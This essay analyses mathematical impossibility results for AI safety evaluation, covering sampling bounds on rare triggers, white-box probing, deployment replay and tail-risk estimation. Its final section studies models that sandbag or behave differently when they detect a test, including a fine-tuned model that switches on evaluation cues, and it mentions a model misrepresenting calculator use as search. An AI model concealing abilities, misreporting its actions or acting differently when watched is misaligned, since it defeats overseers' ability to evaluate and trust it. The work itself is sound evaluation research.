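# Class-level impossibility results in AI safety: what they rule out and where their assumptions fail

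## What a class-level impossibility result says and how it is proved

Developers and outside evaluators check the safety of AI systems by running tests, scoring which parts of an input drove an output and inspecting a model's internal computations, and they put filters around the model. A class-level impossibility result is a mathematical proof that every method of some defined kind fails at a defined task under stated assumptions. Computer science has a long record of such proofs. In computability theory, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, counted more than 100 impossibility proofs in distributed computing, which studies separate processes that coordinate through messages or shared memory. Researchers in AI safety have borrowed techniques from both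 fields, and they likewise hope that a proof can spare them from trying methods one at a time.

### The logical form

Such a result has the following shape:

*For every method m in class M, there is a system s in set S on which m fails at task T.*

A benchmark failure shows much less than the theorem does. It concerns one method on the few systems tested, and leaves open whether a better version of the method would succeed. The theorem covers every version that belongs to M, including those nobody has thought of yet.

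Because the two clauses come in this order, the system may depend on the method, and the theorem need not supply a single system that defeats every method in the class. For example, for each fixed set of test questions there may be a dangerous model that passes, even if some other set would expose that model. The theorem also does not show that the method fails on any system that people have built, since the proof needs only one bad case, which can be invented.

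Every theorem of this kind fixes five things: the method class, the access its methods have to the system, the set of systems they must handle, the task, and the standard of success. The standard may be a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every system in the set, or success on average. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, specifies all five. The method class includes every way of estimating risk from a limited number of test results, with access only to the model's outputs. The systems are models that switch behaviour on a hidden feature of the input that is rare in testing and common in use. The task is to estimate the average harm in use, and the standard is the expected error on the worst such model. Srivastava proves a lower bound on this error when the tests are unlikely to hit the hidden feature. With a good enough probe of the model's internals,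 the bound no longer applies, and the error shrinks as samples accumulate. But Srivastava's white-box evaluator can also sample the inputs the model meets in use, so the improvement is not all due to seeing the internals.

Changing any one of the five can void the conclusion, even if the change looks like a technicality. Lynch recounts a proof, written with two colleagues, that certain protocols with only finitely many packet labels cannot deliver messages reliably over a channel that loses packets. The proof also assumed a limit on how many packets a message needs in the best case. Other researchers then found a protocol that works with finitely many labels when that limit is removed. The protocol is poor because it needs more and more packets as time goes on, but it showed that the impossibility result depended on the odd-looking assumption.

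### The indistinguishable pair

Lynch found that all the proofs in that collection rest on the idea that a process must act the same way in two situations if it receives the same information in both. The same argument applies to the evaluation of AI systems.

1. Take any method in the class and write down everything it can observe.
2. Construct two systems, one with the property of interest and one without it.
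3. Show that the method observes exactly the same thing on both.
4. The verdict depends only on what the method observes, so it is the same for both systems.
5. The correct verdicts differ, so the method is wrong about at least one of them.

The two systems form an indistinguishable pair. The only condition on the method in step 1 is that it belongs to the class, so the conclusion holds for every method in the class.

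An early case in Lynch's collection, by Cremers and Hibbard, concerns two processes that share a resource only one may use at a time. They coordinate through a single memory variable with two possible values, and each must get a fair turn. Cremers and Hibbard showed that with only two values, there are always two situations in which the variable has the same value and the first process is in the same state, but the second process is using the resource in one and has not requested it in the other. The first process should wait in one situation and proceed in the other, but it cannot distinguish between them. A variable with three values is enough to solve the problem.

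A case closer to safety testing involves programs that take a twenty-bit input, which gives 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. Program A answers safely on all of them. Program B is the same except for one input, on which its answer is unsafe. An evaluator may run 10,000 distinct tests and must then approve or reject the program.

Suppose first that the evaluator follows a fixed rule. On A, the rule tries 10,000 inputs and leaves 1,038,576 untried. B's exception can be any of the untried inputs, in which case the evaluator gets the same 10,000 answers from B as from A and must return the same verdict.

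Random testing helps slightly, because nobody can place the exception in advance where the tests are certain to miss it. If the exception is at a random position, 10,000 distinct tests include it with probability 10,000/1,048,576, or just under 1%. Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't improve these odds, because every answer is safe until the exception is found, so earlier answers don't help in choosing the next test. Whatever rule the evaluator uses, the probability of rejecting A and the probability of approving B add up to at least 99%.

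If the evaluator can read the code, and B contains a line that compares the input with 611,953 and branches, the exception is visible. The two programs matched only in the outputs that the evaluator saw, and their code was always different. Microsoft's engineers found the same contrast in ordinary software. In April 2007, the company patched a serious flaw in the Windows code that reads animated cursors, which extensive testing with random variations of valid files had missed. A tool that followed the program's branches and solved for inputs that would take each branch the other way produced a crashing file in under eight hours, after 7,706 test cases.

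Reading the code is a change of access. Changes to the other four elements void the result just as completely:

| Element | In the twenty-bit example | A change that voids the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Method class | Any rule that tries up to 10,000 inputs and gives a verdict from the answers | Allow rules that try all 1,048,576 |
| Access | Inputs and outputs only | Let the evaluator read the code |
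| Systems | Any program with at most one unsafe input | Only programs that are fully safe or unsafe on at least 1% of inputs; 10,000 random tests then miss the problem with probability below 10<sup>−43</sup> |
| Task | Decide whether the program is safe on every input | Estimate the share of unsafe inputs to within one percentage point; "zero" is always close enough |
| Standard | Correct on every program | Correct on average, where one program in a thousand has an exception; approving everything is then right 99.9% of the time |

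Some of these escapes are more useful than others. An evaluator who approves everything meets the relaxed standard in the last row but provides no protection. In other settings, a method that fails in the worst case can still work well on average. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies checkers that run a program for a fixed number of steps and approve it if nothing forbidden happens. In a sample of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step run caught every unsafe program that Pérez-Acle could classify. Pérez-Acle also wrote programs that run the checker on themselves and then do the opposite of its prediction. Every checker that stopped the run early was wrong on all of these programs. Which result matters depends on whether anyone has a reason to write such programs.

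### What the evaluator can see

Of the five elements, AI developers most directly control access. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system. For a neural network, that includes its weights (the numbers that training sets), its activations (the intermediate values it computes on a given input), its gradients (how the output would shift under small changes) and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access lies in between and may be only the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. The paper adds a fourth kind, outside-the-box access, which covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own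 test results.

These levels of access determine which techniques an evaluator can use. Test sets and hand-written attacks need only black-box access. Gradient-based attacks, studies of the network's internal mechanisms, and further training to bring out dormant abilities need white-box access or something close to it. Inspecting the training data needs outside-the-box access, which the weights alone do not provide. So a theorem about methods that read weights does not cover an evaluator who also has the training records.

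*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations, so theorems about black-box methods apply widely. But black-box access is less clearly defined in practice than in a proof. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access for outside evaluators, based on how much access they have to the model and how much information they have about it. The lowest level, AL1, is black-box access with minimal information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. Under their definition, a black-box evaluator sometimes sees the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before its answer. A theorem about methods that see only final answers does not automatically cover that evaluator, because two systems that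 give the same answers may reason differently.

### Too little information, too much computation, no algorithm

In the twenty-bit example, the evaluator fails for lack of information. The 10,000 answers are compatible with both programs, so no amount of computing power can use them to tell the programs apart. Limits of this kind hold without any unproved assumption about which calculations are hard. To get past them, the evaluator has to observe more, or observe something else.

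Suppose instead that the evaluator has the code, but the program scrambles the input with a one-way function and compares the result with a stored value, rather than comparing the input itself with a visible number. A one-way function is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. The code now contains everything needed to determine which input triggers the unsafe answer. If the input has twenty bits, the evaluator can try every possibility. If it has 256 bits, there are about 10<sup>77</sup> possibilities, too many to search. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, and such proofs usually assume that some mathematical problem is hard. Srivastava distinguishes the two kinds of limit. One theorem in that paper uses a trapdoor function, which is a one-way function that can be reversed with a secret key. Whoever holds the key can trigger unsafe behaviour that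 no efficient evaluator without it can distinguish from safe behaviour, except with negligible probability.

In a third kind of case, no procedure can always give the right verdict, even if the evaluator has the code and unlimited time. For example, a program might run an arbitrary computation and perform a forbidden action only if that computation finishes. The program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A checker that was always right about such programs could decide whether any computation halts, which Turing proved impossible. Rice's theorem extends this result to almost every question about what programs do. Pérez-Acle's checker falls under this case because it has the rule, the program's code and unlimited time, so its failure isn't due to missing information or limited computing time.

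Pérez-Acle shows that if each program may run for at most a set number of steps, a checker can settle every question by running the program. But a checker that is never wrong must use nearly that many steps on some program. With this limit, an algorithm can solve a problem that none could solve without it, but if the limit is large, the computation required may still be prohibitive.

It matters which of these sources is responsible because a remedy for one may not work for another. White-box access can help an evaluator who lacks information, but it may not help when the obstacle is a one-way function. A faster computer helps when a computation takes too long, but not when there are too few observations. When no algorithm exists, people usually restrict which programs may run.

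### Screening safety proposals

The idea of using such theorems to sift proposals for safe AI comes from computer science. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in a 2021 passage quoted in the forum essay *The Control Problem*, says it is standard practice to show that a problem is not unsolvable before investing in it or choosing an approach. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys the theorems that might bear on AI and sorts them by mechanism into five categories: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, tradeoffs and intractability. Indistinguishability is the argument from matched pairs, and intractability concerns how much computation a problem requires.

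In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy found some of the theorems too specific to be very useful and others limited by implicit assumptions. They concluded that the deductive results rule out guarantees of 100% security, which leaves high-probability guarantees open. Decades earlier, Lynch had noticed that most system builders carry on after being told that their goal is provably impossible, because they can settle for something that works often enough. The theorem makes them clearer about what they are promising.

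On an online forum for AI alignment, one contributor asked whether anyone had proved that an AI cannot be both strong and safe. With such a theorem, one could ask of every safety plan which of the theorem's assumptions it breaks. The contributor had only a rough sketch of a theorem, and a reply pointed to Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey. Asking which assumption a plan breaks is still a good test, because any successful plan must break at least one, and whoever proposes the plan has to name it.

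Screening goes wrong when the conclusion covers more than the proof does. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) presents its corollaries as eliminating "entire classes of proposed solutions" to alignment, including training a model on written principles, having AI systems debate each other before a judge, interpretability research and automated safety verification. The reason given for the first two is that they require universal approximation, the capacity of a family of networks to imitate practically any function, and that this leads to catastrophe. But a family rich enough to contain every dangerous function also contains harmless ones. Proving that some member of the family is catastrophic therefore doesn't rule out training on written principles, because that would require showing that this training produces a dangerous member.

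## Testing by sampling when dangerous behaviour is rare

Most safety testing is a form of sampling. An evaluator runs the model on some inputs, scores the outputs and uses the average score to predict how the model will behave in use. The prediction is poor when the dangerous behaviour depends on a kind of input that is common in use but rare in the tests. In one of Srivastava's two examples, a language model is tested on a benchmark that contains almost no abusive messages, then released to users whose messages are almost all abusive. In the other, a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow is sold to someone in a snowy region.

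The theorems use the following quantities:

- ε is the trigger rate in evaluation, the probability that a test input is a trigger.
- δ is the trigger rate in deployment, which is larger than ε.
- L is the loss gap, the difference between the average harm on triggers and the average harm on ordinary inputs. Harm runs from 0 to 1.
- m is the number of test inputs.

The evaluator wants to know the deployment risk, the average harm per input in use. If half of real inputs are triggers, and the model does maximum harm (scored as 1) on those and none on the rest, the deployment risk is 0.5.

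### Random test inputs

A passive evaluator draws m inputs at random from the evaluation distribution and sees only the outputs. Srivastava uses an indistinguishable pair of models to prove that, however the evaluator turns these outputs into an estimate, its expected error on the worst model is at least (δL/4)(1−ε)<sup>m</sup>.

1. Take a safe model and an unsafe one that give the same outputs on every input except the triggers. In use, the unsafe model's risk is higher by at least δL, so the two correct answers are at least δL apart.
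2. Each test input misses the triggers with probability at least 1−ε. All m inputs miss them with probability at least (1−ε)<sup>m</sup>.
3. When they all miss, the evaluator sees the same outputs from both models and has to report the same estimate.
4. That estimate falls on one side of the midpoint between the two correct answers. For the model whose answer lies on the other side, it is off by at least δL/2.
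5. Suppose a coin toss decides which model the evaluator gets. The outputs reveal nothing about the toss, so the estimate is on the wrong side half the time, and the average error is at least δL/4.
6. Multiplying by the probability in step 2 gives the bound on the average error over the two models. The error on the worse of the two can't be smaller than the average.

Step 4 ignores any error the evaluator makes on the other model. The two errors always add up to at least δL, so counting both gives a lower bound of δL/2. The paper's bound of δL/4 is correct but half as large.

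Suppose one test input in 100,000 is a trigger (ε = 0.00001), the evaluator runs 10,000 tests, half of real inputs are triggers, and L is 1. The tests miss every trigger with probability 0.99999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 0.905. The expected error is then at least 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11, and at least about 0.23 with the sharper constant. If the model is harmless on ordinary inputs, an evaluator who ran no tests and always answered 0.25 would be off by 0.25, so the 10,000 tests improve the estimate very little.

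More tests help, but slowly. The first trigger appears after 100,000 samples on average, and the evaluator needs ln(20)/ε, or about 300,000, to have a 95% probability of seeing at least one. If triggers were ten times rarer in testing, the required number would be ten times larger. It doesn't depend on δ, because nothing about the users changes what the tester draws.

### Test inputs chosen by the evaluator

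People who attack a model to find its faults choose each input based on the model's earlier answers, rather than at random. For such an adaptive evaluator, Srivastava proves a lower bound of (εL/4)(1−mε).

The construction behind this bound places the triggers at random, using a hash function that assigns each possible input a number between 0 and 1. Inputs with numbers below ε are triggers. Any m of these numbers are independent of one another, so earlier answers do not help the evaluator find a trigger. Each new query hits a trigger with probability ε, however the evaluator chooses it, and the probability that at least one of the m queries does so is at most mε.

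But the hash scatters the triggers over the users' inputs in the same way, so on average users hit them at rate ε too, and δ disappears from the formula. The bound can never exceed εL/4. With the numbers used above, it is about 0.00000225, roughly 50,000 times smaller than the passive one. An evaluator who called all these unsafe models safe would underestimate their risk by only εL on average. So the theorem shows that skilful questioning can't find triggers of this kind, but it doesn't settle whether they could hide a large risk. Srivastava acknowledges this and gets a large gap between δ and ε only from a separate theorem that assumes cryptographic hardness.

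That assumption is stronger than necessary when the evaluator is purely black-box. In the earlier example, a twenty-bit program has one unsafe input at a random position. If half of all real requests are that input, the deployment risk is 0.5, but the 10,000 tests still almost always miss it. The example requires no cryptography. The risk is large because users' inputs are correlated with the unsafe input, and the tests miss it because the evaluator doesn't know what users send.

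### What white-box access adds

Srivastava presents white-box probing as a way past these limits. A probe is a classifier that reads the model's internal state and guesses whether the current input is a trigger. Its quality γ is the share of triggers it flags, plus the share of ordinary inputs it lets through, minus 1. A perfect probe has γ = 1 and a useless one has γ = 0. The theorem gives a number of samples that is enough to estimate the deployment risk to within an error e, with failure probability at most η:

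18/(γ²e²) × ln(12/η)

The theorem relies on the white-box evaluator being able to sample the inputs users send, as well as read the internals. It requires the stated number of samples from deployment and the same number from evaluation. The absence of the trigger rate ε from this formula therefore doesn't show that reading the internals alone removes the obstacle.

With γ = 0.8 and both e and η set to 0.05, the white-box formula gives 18/(0.64 × 0.0025) × ln(240), or roughly 62,000 samples from each source. A black-box evaluator given deployment samples can run the model on them, score the outputs and take the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one, ln(2/η)/(2e²) samples are enough, which is 738 here. The white-box formula requires about 39,500 even with a perfect probe.

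Both formulas give numbers that suffice, and a tighter analysis of the probe might lower the larger one. The comparison still shows that the key assumption concerns the evaluator's information about deployment. This estimation problem can't be solved without such information, even with access to the internals. Deployment samples provide it and make access to the internals unnecessary. A good probe might expose a trigger and let the evaluator measure how much harm it causes, but it can't reveal how often people will send that trigger.

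The white-box proof also contains a mistake. It relies on its estimates of the harm on triggers and on ordinary inputs being right on average, but the last step of the argument for this drops a factor equal to the share of triggers. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, which makes γ 0.8, and that a tenth of real inputs are triggers with harm 1 and the rest are harmless. The true risk is then 0.1, but with unlimited deployment samples the paper's formulas converge to about 0.012, which is outside the promised margin of 0.05.

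Better algebra would fix that, but the theorem also takes its harm scores from evaluation samples, which may contain no triggers. If only one test input in 100,000 is a trigger, 62,000 samples will more often than not contain none, and the evaluator cannot measure the harm on triggers. Scoring the deployment samples instead would avoid this problem, but the average of those scores is already the estimate the evaluator needs.

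### The precedent in reliability engineering

The 738 samples from deployment are enough to estimate the average harm to within 0.05, but they provide little evidence about a failure that must happen less than once in a billion uses. To show with 95% confidence that the failure is that rare, an evaluator would need about three billion representative samples without a failure. Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades before anyone raised it for AI.

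*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail with probability 10<sup>−9</sup> during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10<sup>10</sup> hours between failures. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fault-tolerant hardware was so expensive that tests could rarely use more than ten copies, and an estimate based on one failure would be very imprecise.

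Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. Reliability growth models do this by fitting a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs. In one program the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six bugs. Assuming, generously, that the rate would keep following the curve, they found that the program would reach the required rate after 23 bugs, but that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

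Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a long run without failures proves. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, the probability of surviving another t hours after t<sub>0</sub> failure-free hours is t<sub>0</sub>/(t<sub>0</sub> + t). So 1,000 failure-free hours give even odds of surviving another 1,000, and even odds of surviving another billion require a billion failure-free hours first.

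An observer who starts out confident will end up more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the starting belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants even odds that software will run for a million hours without failing, but who will test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the conclusion before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini also considered the developer's track record, redundant versions of the software and mathematical proof as other sources of support, and found that each helped less than people hoped. Their calculation assumes that the tests statistically match real use. Srivastava's passive bound covers the case where they don't.

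AI is easier to test in one respect, because copies of a language model are much cheaper than copies of a flight computer and a developer can run thousands in parallel. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test would take about 16 months. Widely used language models don't fit this exception because they receive inputs so quickly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. As use of a model grows, its failure rate per query has to fall to keep the number of failures constant.

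### Testing on replayed traffic

If test inputs differ from real ones, an obvious remedy is to test on real ones. A developer can't sample a new model's users before release, but it has the conversations people held with the previous model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after release the same grader checked real traffic.

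Replay is meant to raise ε to δ. If the two were equal, the passive bound would become (δL/4)(1−δ)<sup>m</sup>, which is small for every δ because common triggers show up in the sample and rare ones add little to the average harm. With 100,000 samples, it never exceeds one millionth of L. The result depends on how closely replayed traffic matches real traffic. Under Srivastava's rule, if the two distributions differ by at most τ in total variation, meaning that no set of inputs differs in probability by more than τ, the mismatch adds at most τL to the error.

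When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time in the categories that could be compared. Predictions from OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error in the predicted rates of a factor of 1.5.

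Over all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, however, replay did not predict rates better than simply assuming that each would stay the same as for the previous model. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that it would. Replay did better on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about, and worse on most of the others.

The largest forecast error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, a factor of 21. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay environment and the real one. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of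 about 2.5. So the change in what users wrote, which corresponds to the gap between ε and δ, contributed less to the largest errors than the imperfect replay environment did. That finding covers successive versions of one product over about eight months, and a release with new tools could change what people ask for much more abruptly. The data also left out business customers, programmers using the model through its API, and conversations with attached files, so a trigger common in those settings could still have been rare in the replay.

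Outside evaluators usually have no such records. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replaced the private conversations with about 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Despite the data's age, the predicted rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones on average. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) than for the rest. They were larger because WildChat contains little of that kind of work, so the test inputs were least representative of real ones there.

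Even perfect replay can't reveal a behaviour too rare to appear in it. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a behaviour must occur at a rate of about 0.003% for an evaluator to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 100,000 samples. This comes from solving the earlier formula, ln(20)/ε, for the rate. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a run of one million, but would happen about 100 times in a billion. Even if the failure were catastrophic, it would barely change Srivastava's measure of risk, which averages harms that can't exceed 1.

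### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Tests in which nothing goes wrong can still contain signs of some rare failures. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt it refuses a thousand times may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

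Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use these small probabilities to forecast how a model will behave over many more queries than they tested. They measure each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to estimate the highest elicitation probability among, say, 100,000 queries.

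When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They only made forecasts for query sets up to 1,000 times larger than the evaluation set, because they had to run the larger set to check each forecast. The method underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

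These forecasts don't refute the passive bound, because they assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the worst queries continue a trend visible in the less bad ones. A trigger of the kind Srivastava describes breaks the second assumption even when the first holds. If one query in 100,000 contains the trigger and the model behaves safely on all the others, a sample of 900 will almost certainly miss it, and the ten highest scores will be those of a safe model. Extrapolation works by considering only systems whose dangerous behaviour diminishes gradually from the worst queries to the less bad ones.

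In importance sampling, the evaluator samples from an altered version of the model that fails often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered version once in ten, with every harmful answer exactly 1,000 times likelier than before. Among 500 answers from the altered version, about 50 will be harmful. Each counts as one thousandth of a failure, and dividing the total by 500 gives the original rate of about one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the evaluator would have only a 5% chance of seeing any failure.

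Angell and colleagues build the altered version by adding a vector to the model's activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. They match the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust the weights instead and estimate probabilities as low as 10<sup>−9</sup>. On events rarer than one in ten million, such as the appearance of particular words, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. The 1993 papers treated rates this low as beyond the reach of testing. But the two models in these experiments were small by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. In both methods, the evaluator uses white-box access to produce failures that ordinary sampling would take far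 too long to find.

The correction's accuracy depends on how well the altered model covers the ways the original can fail. If the altered model almost never produces one kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low, but occasionally a single sample with an enormous weight will make it far too high. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that existing estimators for the rarest events can be systematically biased or collapse to an estimate of zero. Such a zero could be mistaken for evidence of safety. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers whose internal representations suggest that a failure is becoming more likely.

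The methods of Angell and Yang estimate how often a model fails on a prompt the evaluator already has, but they don't find the prompt. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to another. Williams and colleagues suggest applying the same correction to inputs, by oversampling the stored conversations most likely to cause misbehaviour and then reweighting the results. That could make it practical to measure a one-in-ten-million failure if the conversations that cause it are already in the records. It would not help with requests that people only start to make once the new model can handle them.

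## Inferring honesty or inability from behaviour

The sampling methods above assume that a model responds to a test input as it would to the same input in use. That assumption fails if the model detects signs of a test and changes its behaviour in response. It might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on a test of dangerous ability, or behave well only when someone seems to be watching. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

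The trigger is now the absence of any sign of testing, so its rate in the sampling bounds is zero during evaluation. An evaluator who draws enough samples will eventually encounter a rare trigger, but no number of tests of the same kind will produce this one.

### A floor on ability but no ceiling

Whether an evaluator can expose a hidden ability depends partly on what the evaluator can perceive. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) describes each agent, whether evaluator or model, by how it divides inputs into non-overlapping classes (a partition). Two inputs are in the same class if the agent can't tell them apart. Mahran assumes that an agent gives the same reply to every input in a class.

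One agent is at least as sharp as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates. Mahran proves two results about an examinee and its evaluator:

- *Emulation from above.* An examinee at least as sharp as its evaluator can work out how the evaluator would classify each input, ignore any finer differences, and reply as a less sharp agent would.
- *Detection from below.* An examinee that can't separate two inputs gives both the same reply. If no reply is acceptable for both, it fails on at least one.

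A reduced version of Mahran's example needs only four inputs. Each is a worked solution to a problem, with either sound or flawed reasoning and a final answer of either 3 or 8. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so it sorts the solutions into two classes. It uses what Mahran calls the echo test, in which it sends a solution and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from the original, which here means any solution with the same final answer.

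Three examinees take the test. The expert sees both the reasoning and the answer but hides its ability to judge reasoning. The peer, like the evaluator, sees only the answer. The misreader also ignores the reasoning and reads every 8 as a 3.

| Solution sent | Expert's reply | Peer's reply | Misreader's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, 3 | Sound, 3 | Sound, 3 | Sound, 3 |
| Flawed, 3 | Sound, 3 | Sound, 3 | Sound, 3 |
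| Sound, 8 | Sound, 8 | Sound, 8 | Sound, 3 (fails) |
| Flawed, 8 | Sound, 8 | Sound, 8 | Sound, 3 (fails) |

The misreader has only one class, so it must give the same reply to all four solutions, and any reply fails on at least two of them. The expert and the peer both pass with identical replies. A pass therefore shows that an examinee can at least tell a 3 from an 8, but not whether it can do more. A failure would show a limit on the examinee's ability only if the evaluator could assume that it was trying, because the expert could also have failed on purpose.

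If the evaluator also reads the reasoning, a willing expert can return flawed solutions for flawed ones, pass on all four and so prove that it can judge reasoning. The sharper evaluator can therefore establish a higher minimum level of ability. But an expert that hides this ability fails on the two flawed solutions, as does the peer that lacks it, so the evaluator still can't tell concealment from inability. Mahran proves the general result that if an examinee exactly reproduces a weaker agent's behaviour, no evaluator that sees only behaviour can distinguish the two, however sharp it is.

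An evaluator who treats failure as a sign of concealment does worse. In the original test, this evaluator would accuse the honest misreader and clear the dishonest expert. Mahran shows that, with exhaustive testing, this rule flags every honest examinee that misses a distinction the evaluator draws and never flags a concealer that passes as the evaluator's equal.

Some of this theory's idealisations matter little. For example, an examinee that replies at random may pass by luck, but its chance of passing on both of two inputs it cannot tell apart is at most one in four. If the evaluator repeats each input ten times, its chance of passing every time falls below one in a million.

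A more serious limitation is that the theory measures the ability to tell inputs apart, which may be necessary for a task but is not sufficient. A program that copies its input passes the echo test without understanding anything. Language models can repeat their prompts, so they already tell inputs apart as well as this measure allows, and the result about catching weak examinees rarely applies to them. In practice, evidence of a language model's minimum ability comes from the problems it solves. If it solves 50 hard problems whose answers it could not have guessed or memorised, it can solve problems of that kind.

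### Two policies that match under test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies a similar argument to a model's alignment, meaning whether it follows the intended norms in every situation. A hypothesis about the model specifies a policy, which gives the probability of each action after any history of interaction. The policy may also depend on a signal that carries information about whether a test is under way. The theorem has three assumptions:

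1. The evaluator observes behaviour on only a finite set of histories.
2. The possible policies include some that react to the signal.
3. Two different hypotheses have policies that agree on every tested history and differ on some untested one.

No behavioural test of this kind can determine which of the two hypotheses is true. The probability of any test record is the product of two factors, one for the evaluator's choices and one for the model's responses. The evaluator's factor is the same under both hypotheses, and by the third assumption so is the model's. Each possible record therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, and no rule for reading the records can do better than chance.

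Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails are visible in every test layout but in only half of the deployment layouts. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 episodes each, they failed at nearly the same rate in testing (0.009% and 0.008%), but in deployment the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. Removing the guardrails from some test layouts would have exposed the difference.

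The demonstration on a real model used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with publicly available weights. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned it to print the label REFUSE when the system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation) announced an evaluation, and COMPLY when it announced deployment. Both behaviours were harmless, and the labels only showed which policy the model was following. When given the system prompts used in training, the model printed the right label for every new user request.

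With reworded system prompts, the model printed the right label in 459 of 2,880 cases, or 15.9%. In two thirds of the cases it printed neither label, and it printed COMPLY for one of the 1,440 reworded deployment prompts. So the model had learned to react to particular wording rather than to recognize tests in general. An evaluator who rephrased the announcement would have noticed something odd. Santos-Grueiro offers the model only as proof that such a policy can exist, and it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one.

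### How much the theorems add

Santos-Grueiro's theorem adds little to the near-truism that nobody can tell a perfect imitation from the original. Its third assumption already supplies two policies that match under test, and its conclusion is that the test can't separate them. The proof doesn't need the model to react to signs of testing, and would work equally well with the twenty-bit programs that differ on one untested input.

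The same paper contains a more useful result, which limits how differently a model can behave in tests and in real use. The probability of any behaviour can differ between the two settings by at most √(2I), where I is the amount of information the model's inputs carry about whether it is in a test. A closely related calculation shows that if half of a model's inputs come from tests, and nobody could identify these from the inputs alone with more than 55% accuracy, then the rate of any behaviour can differ by at most ten percentage points. This gives evaluators a reason to make tests resemble real use, for instance by replaying real conversations. But a ten-point difference is still large if the behaviour is catastrophic.

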